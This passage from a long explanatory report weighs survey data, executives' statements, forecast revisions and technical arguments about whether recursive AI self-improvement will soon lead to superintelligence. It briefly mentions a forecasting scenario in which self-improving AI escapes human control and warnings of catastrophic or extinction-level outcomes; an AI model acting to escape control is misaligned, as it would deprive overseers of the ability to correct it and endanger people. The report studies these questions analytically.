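|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. They imply that the experts' overall median falls after 2050 but before 2065, and that the experts saw about a one in five chance of AGI within 13 years, which is hard to call remote. On another question, they gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would have an impact comparable to the rise of humans.

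Researchers don't treat the danger as remote either. AI Impacts asked them how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer in 2024 was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. These are guesses about something that has never happened, so the exact percentages mean little.

Both surveys are somewhat out of date. The longest 50% time horizon on METR's tasks rose from about 40 minutes to at least 16 hours between when AI Impacts ran its survey and when it published the results. AI Impacts also thinks it probably has too few respondents from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues it recruits from. The 2026 panel is more recent, but it answered six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

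### What researchers say about self-improvement itself

Few studies include direct questions to researchers about automating their own work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The others came from nonprofits and the rest of the industry.

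Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Sixteen doubted, for technical reasons, that it would lead to explosive growth. At least 11 therefore considered the risk severe but doubted explosive growth, so sorting practitioners into believers and sceptics would misrepresent them.

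The interviewees' views differed mainly by where they worked. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work and a company researcher who thought the change would be gradual and visible. Participants who knew the Chinese, German and British research communities described widespread scepticism there.

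The sample can't show how common any of these views is, though the interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and sought out authors who had written about self-improvement. They found ten of the 25 interviewees through recommendations and professional contacts, including some made in a programme that trains AI safety researchers.

A more recent survey used a larger but still small sample. Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It described recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results:

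| | Exists already | Within two years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 26.2% | 21.4% | 2.9% |
| AGI | 22.3% | 24.3% | 3.9% |

Nearly half of the respondents thought self-improvement was already here or imminent, about a month before METR published its findings. Another 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. Many in the first group must have meant something weaker than a system that builds its successor without human involvement, since no such system exists. About 6% thought superintelligence already existed, which suggests that some respondents used very loose definitions.

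According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 69.6% of the same researchers thought superintelligence would require a fundamental breakthrough, and 52.4% thought AGI would. But 66% also thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. The two AGI figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents must hold both views. Thinking that AGI requires a breakthrough therefore doesn't always mean expecting a long wait.

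None of these surveys covers the many practitioners who deploy AI models in ordinary businesses and don't publish research. These engineers see every day how models fail in use. The surveys don't show whether they expect superintelligence sooner or later than researchers do.

### What company leaders say

Leaders of AI companies speak more often than ordinary researchers and reach a far larger audience. Researchers who surveyed their colleagues complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out a wide range of views (Tech Brew, 2025).

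Several of those practitioners expect rapid change. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has among its co-authors Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Their co-authorship shows that senior people at three companies consider the question worth serious study, but not that they agree on a date.

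Google's leaders have become more direct about recursive self-improvement (RSI). In October 2026 its co-founder Sergey Brin described the company as "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to *2027*, by the blogger The Random Archivist. Two weeks later Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that he expected more of this over the next year. Elon Musk had said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's models, as quoted in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

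These remarks are mostly about AI speeding up research that people still direct. Pichai could be right about the coming year even if superintelligence is no closer than the surveys suggest. OpenAI has said that being able to pursue rapid self-improvement doesn't mean it should.

Other prominent figures reject this outlook. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, which is a claim about one particular method. Gizmodo reported that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, had called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and that Marc Benioff of Salesforce had likened the excitement over AGI to hypnosis. Suleyman's objection is partly about what is worth building, so a person could share it and still believe that superintelligence is close.

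Opposition to a slowdown is also weak evidence of when someone expects superintelligence. When Amodei called on AI companies to slow down in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company supported him, while Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed, The Indian Express noted. Huang might think superintelligence is far away, or he might expect it soon and think a slowdown would do more harm than good.

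John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gave the Associated Press a more specific reason for calm that month. He said that for years researchers have used each generation of models to write code for the next, and that attempts to have models train better models had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. This view of self-improvement as real and ordinary fits the autoresearch results well, but Thickstun was speaking before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

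### Who changed their minds after METR's report

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes and regularly revises its predictions. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which self-improving AI escapes human control. The group uses two milestones. An "automated coder" exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

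| Date | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding moves 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

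A major reason for the later dates in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) was that the group had come to expect less help from AI before coding was fully automated. METR's report bears directly on that assumption. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if METR is right, AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had projected for five months later. Their new forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. They published it five days after METR's report and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

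The movement came partly from new data and partly from Kokotajlo lowering the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he reduced the required 80% time horizon from three years to one after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. By August the group was looking for other methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes it as unclear which time horizon would be enough, or whether any would.

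Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shifted his forecast further. Anthropic had predicted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, and he gave that about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* In the first half of 2026, several models programmed better than he had expected. According to 80,000 Hours, he said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong about how much research would speed up, and called the findings a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. His colleague Buck Shlegeris now puts the chance that a company will build superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

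The most alarming statement came from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) treats this as an outlier. Even among people who fear extreme risks from AI, most think such risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

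Some who expect rapid progress thought the reaction went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that others have begun to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also asks why anyone needed METR's confirmation to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves for months. The question is fair, but companies have an interest in making such claims, so independent confirmation is a good reason to change one's mind.

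Others changed their views less or not at all. The philosopher Toby Ord attributes part of the rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores to a one-time jump from the much larger training run behind Claude Mythos, and estimates the underlying acceleration at only about 1.4 times. Naam published his case against the forecasts after the report came out, but he used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released records as detailed as OpenAI's.

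Nearly all the people known to have changed their minds had already taken an intelligence explosion seriously. The latest survey of researchers ended on 9 October, so nobody yet knows whether the report changed opinion across the profession.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a set of 15 hard programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five problems, and earlier models had together solved three, so the advance was smaller than the percentages suggest.

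The panel's time-horizon forecasts fared similarly. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Longer-range forecasts have also begun to look cautious. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least even odds that AI could fine-tune a language model by 2028, and automated systems were doing such work in 2026. In 2025, a quarter of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave no more than a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. By November 2026, 80,000 Hours described such problems as already being solved. If the proofs hold up, those experts were far too pessimistic.

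Forecasters have also expected progress too early. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century. In 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its predicted dates later when the evidence seemed to point that way. Naam, who credits these forecasters with many accurate predictions, finds that agents' performance on real research tasks has fallen well behind what *AI 2027* and similar projections implied.

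Cautious experts have mostly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, while enthusiasts have sometimes overestimated how soon high scores would lead to dependable work. These errors are compatible, and the first is better documented because benchmark scores are easy to check. Neither group's record shows who will be right about superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that experts have no track record in predicting AGI because it has never arrived.

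### What each side stands to gain

AI companies have a reason to say that powerful AI is near, because such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into chips and power. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares. But a company that calls its own product dangerous also invites regulation. Simple exaggeration doesn't fit Anthropic's behaviour either, since METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

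People who play down the prospect of superintelligence can also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need to expand, so a slowdown would hurt it whatever Huang believes about superintelligence. Companies that sell current AI products benefit if customers and lawmakers see AI as ordinary software.

University researchers more often face pressure on their reputations. One interviewee in Field and colleagues' study said that a researcher who talked about an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another thought that academics who discussed it might lose funding. But at the leading companies, managers encourage such conversations, and people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to take jobs there. As a result, each group works among colleagues who agree with it.

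AI safety researchers are also a self-selected group, because someone who thinks superintelligence is centuries away has little reason to spend a career on its dangers. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom spoke openly about human extinction. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts and that safety staff were over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

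The safety community is also small. Cotra and Christiano, two of the people whose warnings attracted the most attention in November, are married to each other. When several of its members become alarmed within days of the same report, their reactions are weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements. METR is also limited because it can examine only companies that cooperate.

Knowing someone's incentives is most useful when nobody can check what they say. A forecast with a date and a definition can be scored no matter who made it. In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to later dates even though his reputation rested on a scenario named after 2027, which counts in his favour. Statements that go against the speaker's own interests also deserve more weight. Anthropic has since told prospective investors in its latest filing that it has crossed its own threshold for dramatically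 accelerated research, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Its safety policy requires much stronger security once it crosses that threshold, and 80,000 Hours reports that the company has said only that it is evaluating the implications.

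## What technical reasons do practitioners give for a long distance?

Practitioners who think superintelligence is far off also give technical reasons, which anyone can examine without knowing what the speaker stands to gain. The best-known arguments concern things that faster coding might not supply, such as judgement across many goals, lasting learning, or experience of the physical world. Most of these arguments predate the results of autumn 2026. Some of the people who made them have since changed employer, and at least one has changed his forecast.

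### Lambert: friction absorbs the gains

Nathan Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects, and was training models at the Allen Institute for AI when he gave the interview in ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War*. He accepts that AI already helps to build better AI. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, his essay of March 2026, argues that the process loses too much along the way to produce a fast takeoff:

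1. A fast takeoff requires models that keep producing better models, gains that grow with each generation, and a loop that loses no efficiency as it runs.
2. Friction weakens all three conditions, and adding agents and computing power brings more repetition and waste.
3. AI will therefore become central to building models, but in hindsight progress will look "more linear than exponential".

Much of the friction arises because agents can automate only narrow research. They are good at lowering one number, such as a model's error on held-out text, but a lower error doesn't guarantee that people will find the model more useful. A company has to improve many things at once without damaging others. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the work that follows pretraining, lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also recalls that AutoML, a set of methods for finding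 network designs automatically, attracted great excitement during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022 but never changed his job. He expects language models to achieve more than AutoML did, but not to replace the best researchers soon.

Friction also grows with the number of agents. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents, and some people can direct 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. Suppose a model can come up with 50 ideas for a problem, all equally likely. If each copy independently proposed one idea, 50 copies would produce about 32 different ideas, 100 copies about 43, and 1,000 copies all 50. Salvaggio similarly argues that agents with the same training converge on similar tasks unless something outside the loop supplies variety.

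Finally, managers decide who gets the chips. Lambert thinks this slows progress only slightly, but he considers it very unlikely that a company would let an AI system manage billions of dollars' worth of computing power entirely on its own.

These frictions stem from what Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called the complexity brake, meaning that further progress gets harder as science learns more about intelligence. Lambert quotes Allen's evidence that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are a weak measure because they give a patent on the transistor the same weight as one on a coat hanger. Each improvement in AI takes more resources than the last, which is better evidence for a brake, but estimates of those resources are too uncertain to show whether the increase outweighs the extra research that AI can do.

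Agents can relieve one of these frictions by supervising each other. Anthropic describes agents that delegate hours of work to other agents, so a researcher need not direct each one. But the delegating agent has the same training as the others, so delegation doesn't make their ideas less similar. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues also support Lambert's point about narrowness. Agents did all the engineering but failed when they had to choose what to measure and when to start again.

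METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled is consistent with Lambert's forecast. He predicted at least a year of rapid progress, and described better engineering as a fixed gain in how fast a company can experiment. A single doubling fits that description. If the rate kept rising without faster growth in staff or chips, that would be evidence against his forecast.

Progress can be "linear" in Lambert's sense and still transform the economy. On the Epoch index, Cunningham and colleagues equate about 4.5 points with a doubling of efficiency. If a model family gained a steady 15 points a year, its progress would be a straight line on the index, but each year's gain would be equivalent to having about ten times as much computing power.

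Lambert thinks AI could soon replace most remote workers, which many people would call AGI, and that agents will take over routine model research as well as engineering. He doubts they will manage the next step, which is finding an entirely new approach. A reader replied that models would overcome the complexity problem by generating useful training data, above all in mathematics, and predicted that the best mathematician in 2027 would be an AI. The proofs announced later in the year made this prediction seem much more plausible.

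### Ng: every model takes too much manual work

Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that AI is not about to improve itself without people because developing models takes so much manual work. People prepare the data for each new ability and adjust a complicated training recipe largely by hand.

His company's newsletter reached a similar conclusion after Anthropic published its essay on self-improvement. The unsigned commentary in *RSI Is the New AGI* calls recursive self-improvement "distant" and predicts that it will take a lot of work and probably several breakthroughs. It emphasizes the difference between an agent that answers an engineer's request and a system that would manage the whole effort.

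Ng is right about the amount of work, but the amount is weak evidence of how quickly it will shrink. The newsletter itself summarises Anthropic's figures for coding, in which Claude's success rate rose between September 2025 and May 2026 from 65% to 90% on routine tasks, and from under 40% to over 80% on substantial ones. Someone who judged the distance in September by how much coding still needed people would have been badly wrong by May.

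Ng infers a long wait from the work that people still do manually, which assumes that this work is much harder to automate than the work already automated. Anthropic's comparison of Claude with its researchers gives him some support, since Claude's proposed next steps were usually worse than the researcher's when the researcher had chosen well. This is evidence of a gap, but nobody has estimated how many years it will take to close. Ng's argument also includes no date or milestone, so no result could yet show that it was wrong.

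### Karpathy: missing abilities and the cost of each "nine"

Andrej Karpathy's doubts became well known through an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 17 October 2025. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) quotes him saying of AI agents that "the models are not there". Rather than hand work to an agent, he preferred to use autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines as a person writes. In the same interview, he gave two main reasons for putting AGI about a decade away.

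One reason practitioners give is that models lack abilities an employee needs, above all the ability to keep learning from their work. A model starts each session with the same weights, whereas a new colleague may learn from a mistake by the next day and understands the project after a year.

The other reason comes from his years leading Tesla's Autopilot programme. Engineers describe reliability by counting nines, so that 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Karpathy's experience was that each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. A car that drives well in a demonstration may have one nine, with most of the work still to come. The same holds for an agent that has to get every step of a long task right:

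| Success at each step | Chance of completing 100 steps without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

This is a good reason not to judge the distance from a demonstration, but it doesn't imply that progress will slow. Each added nine of reliability divides the failure rate by ten, which lets an agent attempt tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. If each nine takes the same amount of work, task length grows exponentially with work. METR's time horizons have also grown exponentially. If they double every seven months, they grow tenfold in about 23 months, so agents would gain roughly one nine every two years. If AI speeds up the engineering, each nine will take less time.

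Research also tolerates failures better than driving does if they are detected, so very high reliability matters most where a mistake is serious and hard to notice.

A more serious gap is that AI agents can't learn lastingly from their work, and keeping notes has not closed it. A company can partly make up for this by training its next model on records of its agents' work, as long as it can tell which attempts were good. The next model would then learn the lessons months later, which would slow recursive self-improvement but not prevent it.

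Karpathy's view of agents changed quickly. On 26 December, ten weeks after the interview, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and suspected he could be ten times more powerful if he combined the new tools properly. He released autoresearch in March 2026 and joined Anthropic on 19 May. TechRadar's *A founding member of OpenAI has joined Anthropic* quotes Nick Joseph, the head of the pretraining team, saying that Karpathy would build a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research.

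He now works on the loop, though he had called its agents unready. His announcement described the next few years of language models as likely to be "especially formative", but it gave no new date for AGI, and he could want the job while still expecting AGI to take a decade. He has clearly changed his mind about coding agents, but his ten-year forecast also depended on other abilities.

### LeCun: language is the wrong foundation

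Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his part in developing deep learning. He left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that the Paris company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

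1. Human-level intelligence requires a system to predict what its actions will do in the physical world, and to remember what it has experienced.
2. Data from cameras and other sensors are messier and harder to predict than text.
3. Language models learn mainly to predict words and keep no lasting memory of their interactions, so making them larger supplies neither ability.
4. Human-level intelligence therefore needs a different kind of system.

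LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is trying to build that system, a "world model" that learns from reality and chooses actions by comparing their predicted consequences. The company would benefit if investors and customers shared his view, although he held it long before he founded the company.

In March 2026, LeCun agreed that language models were becoming very good at writing code, but insisted that this was "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He sounded a little less absolute in June, when, according to Observer, he said that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". He still dismisses the danger. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he also called Amodei "deluded".

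LeCun's argument applies less directly to self-improvement than to human-level intelligence. AI research is done almost entirely with text, code and measurements, and he agrees that language models handle these well. A system could be very bad at predicting how a glass will fall and still find a better way to train its successor. If language models became good enough at research, they could help invent the world models that LeCun thinks are necessary.

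He could reply that inventing a new kind of system takes more than good coding. Lambert thinks so too, and lists world models and continual learning among the advances that today's methods may not reach. Others think a system skilled at AI research would be able to repair its own weaknesses. Agents' failures in open-ended research support the two critics' view for now, but those failures came from poor judgement about experiments, which better knowledge of the physical world wouldn't obviously fix.

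### Chollet: intelligence depends on its surroundings

In 2017, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google and later a co-founder of the AI start-up Ndea, published a broader case against an intelligence explosion, one that applies to any kind of AI.

The first part of Chollet's argument is that an individual's intelligence always fits a particular body, environment and culture. Most of what a person can do comes from language, tools and knowledge that other people built up over centuries. A much cleverer brain in the same surroundings would therefore not be proportionally more capable, and a machine could not become superintelligent just by redesigning its own brain.

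The second part is about science, which Chollet treated as a self-improving system that already exists. Discoveries produce better instruments and methods, which help scientists make further discoveries. Yet science has needed exponential growth in people and money to keep progress roughly steady. He expected AI that improved AI to face the same diminishing returns.

Human history is evidence against a strict reading of the first part. People evolved to live in small groups of foragers, yet with much the same brains they later worked out quantum mechanics and travelled to the Moon. An AI system also would not have to build its surroundings from nothing, since it can use the libraries, software and laboratories that people already have. A narrower version of the claim still holds, because even a brilliant researcher needs experiments and would be limited by a shortage of computing power to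 run them.

The argument from science doesn't account for how AI discoveries could add researchers to the field. Unlike a discovery in physics, one that makes AI models cheaper to run also supplies more researchers. The history of science is good evidence that each step gets harder, but it can't show how much extra effort each step would supply once AI did the research.

### Can models handle problems they have not seen before?

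Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he built a series of benchmarks around unfamiliar puzzles. The nonprofit ARC Prize now runs these benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, places an AI system in small video-game worlds without telling it the rules or the goal. The system has to explore, work out how the world behaves and then plan.

According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, every leading model scored below 1% at the benchmark's launch, while people solved all 135 environments without instructions. For about four months, this strongly supported the view that language models can't handle real novelty.

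| Model | Score under ARC Prize's standard conditions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first two values come from The Decoder, the third from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest from Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

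The scores measure how efficiently an AI plays, not the share of puzzles it solves. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions taken by the second best of ten first-time human players by the number the AI used, squares the result and caps it at 1. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 earns 1% for the level. Squaring exaggerates an improvement from clumsy to efficient play. But the organisers also planned to stop agents at five times the human count, and under that limit a solved level would earn at least 4%. The models of early 2026 must then have failed nearly every level, so the later scores reflect a real change and not just more efficient play.

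OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which harness the tests should use. In August, OpenAI claimed a higher score for GPT-5.6 Sol using its own harness, which kept the model's reasoning between actions and summarised older material when the context filled up. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison requires the same conditions for every model.

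In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two setups and published both results. With the standard harness, which let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, the model scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

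The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to treating the higher score as the model's own. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites critics who attribute the record to heavy optimisation rather than general intelligence. The lower score is the right one for comparing companies. The adapter seems reasonable for testing whether a model can cope with novelty, because letting the model remember its own reasoning reveals nothing about the game.

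In an earlier experiment, researchers working with Duke University built a harness by hand for one known environment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in that environment but zero in an unfamiliar one. The help was unfair because people had put the solution into the software, and it didn't transfer. Astra's adapter worked across the private environments, which the developers had not seen.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with an adapter by 4 December. A small team, Tufa Labs, won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. That system was built for the contest, so its score is weaker evidence about general models, but it shows that high scores don't depend on OpenAI's private software.

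In March, before Astra's result, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After the result, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier, Pixel Magazine reports. His revision is more persuasive because he had no obvious reason to welcome a result that used up his own benchmark in half a year.

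The result also weakens LeCun's claim that systems like Astra lack a world model. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, invented its own shorthand for tracking the situation, and used both to plan, which amounts to a simple world model. The result doesn't test his claim about messy physical data, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

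For the same reason, ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. The ARC-AGI-3 games leave out most of the open-endedness of real work, and the foundation is now considering how to test for recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Unlike these games, an AI research project has no hidden rule that guarantees a solution and no final level that confirms success. Models can now solve some new problems, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether they can tell which new problems are worth solving.

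### Do models only recombine what people have written?

Critics often say that language models rearrange human knowledge without adding to it. According to The News International, LeCun makes a version of this criticism, saying that the models mimic the structure of language but don't know facts. Unsolved problems in mathematics are a hard test because there is no existing proof to copy. AI companies announced several proofs of such problems between September and November 2026, but some are better established than others.

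| Result | Announced | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| A version of the Navier–Stokes problem on the motion of fluids, with an outside force | September, by OpenAI | None known that is comparable to the Riemann check |
| The Riemann hypothesis | 20 November, by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | Certified on 21 November by two organisations |
| The generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions | 20 November, by Alpöge | Not covered by that certificate |
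| VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | November, by Anthropic | None known that is comparable to the Riemann check |

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Alpöge released a proof he had found with an internal version of Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. The proof was about 17 million lines long, far more than any person could read.

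Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement in a file, but someone still has to check that the statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools first compared Alpöge's theorem with the standard version in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Several separate programs then checked the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the checkers worked on an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code, and that two of the programs have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument.

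On this basis the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified the proof a day after its release. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but because of these checks nobody has to take the company's word for it. Thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution.

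Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work on the claimed proof. Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. One step of that method uses calculus in a way that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced this step with transformations applied one after another, and that Claude determined how many the argument required. He credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

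The proof adapts an existing method, and a person chose which one, so defenders of the recombination view could still call it recombination. But most human mathematics also adapts existing methods, and if recombination can settle a question that mathematicians couldn't answer for more than 160 years, the term no longer identifies a limit on what models can do. The proof is also a counterexample to the stronger claim that models can't produce important knowledge absent from their training data.

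This is still far from showing that Claude could direct AI research, because results in mathematics can be checked more reliably than those in any other field. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, but it is still certain enough for two expert organisations to certify. No comparable program can certify that a new training method will produce a better model, so a company has to run the training and then debate what the results mean.

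Salvaggio argues that success on checkable tasks doesn't establish the other abilities self-improvement needs. The Riemann proof doesn't refute this, because a proof is itself checkable. But it does show how far AI can progress on such tasks, which matters because much of AI research consists of code that software can test and algorithms whose speed it can measure. In the rest of the research, people decide what would count as better, and it is unclear whether that part is small enough for advances in the checkable part to sustain overall progress.

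### Would these arguments survive another doubling?

If Anthropic's rate of progress doubled again, to about four times its pace before October 2025, without faster growth in its staff or computing power, some of the arguments would hold up better than others, partly because few of them deny that self-improvement can begin.

| Argument | What it denies | After another doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert's friction | That gains compound into a fast takeoff | Much weaker |
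| Ng's manual work | That AI can soon run the loop without people | Intact if people still direct the work, though "distant" becomes harder to defend |
| Karpathy's nines and missing abilities | That AGI is only a few years away | Intact, but with a shorter wait |
| LeCun's case against language models | That they can reach human-level intelligence | Largely intact |
| Chollet's argument from science | That self-improvement speeds itself up | The conclusion fails, even if each step still gets harder |

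Successive doublings would weaken Lambert's argument the most, because he made a claim about the shape of the curve. He could explain one doubling as a one-time gain from automating engineering, but a second in a row would look like compounding unless it also came from a one-time gain.

Karpathy's argument is about how much work remains, so the wait depends on how fast people and AI do it. If nine years of work remained in October 2026 at the old pace, it would take four and a half years at twice that pace and a little over two years at four times that pace. This assumes the speed-up applies to reliability and lasting learning as well as to benchmark scores. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks at one company, so the actual time saved could be much smaller.

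What the doubling meant for Chollet's argument would depend on its cause. If Anthropic had achieved it by running far more AI researchers on the same chips, he could still say that each step had taken more research effort than the last. But those AI researchers would have come from earlier progress, and he had argued that such feedback would not make progress accelerate.

Faster progress alone would trouble LeCun least, because he thinks language models are heading in the wrong direction. His argument would be challenged more directly if a system built around a language model learned to predict and act reliably in the physical world, since that would show he was wrong about what such systems can do. A language model might also invent the different kind of system he is looking for. He would then be right about language models, but his argument would no longer give a reason to expect a long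 wait.

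## Why do some practitioners treat takeoff as a later problem?

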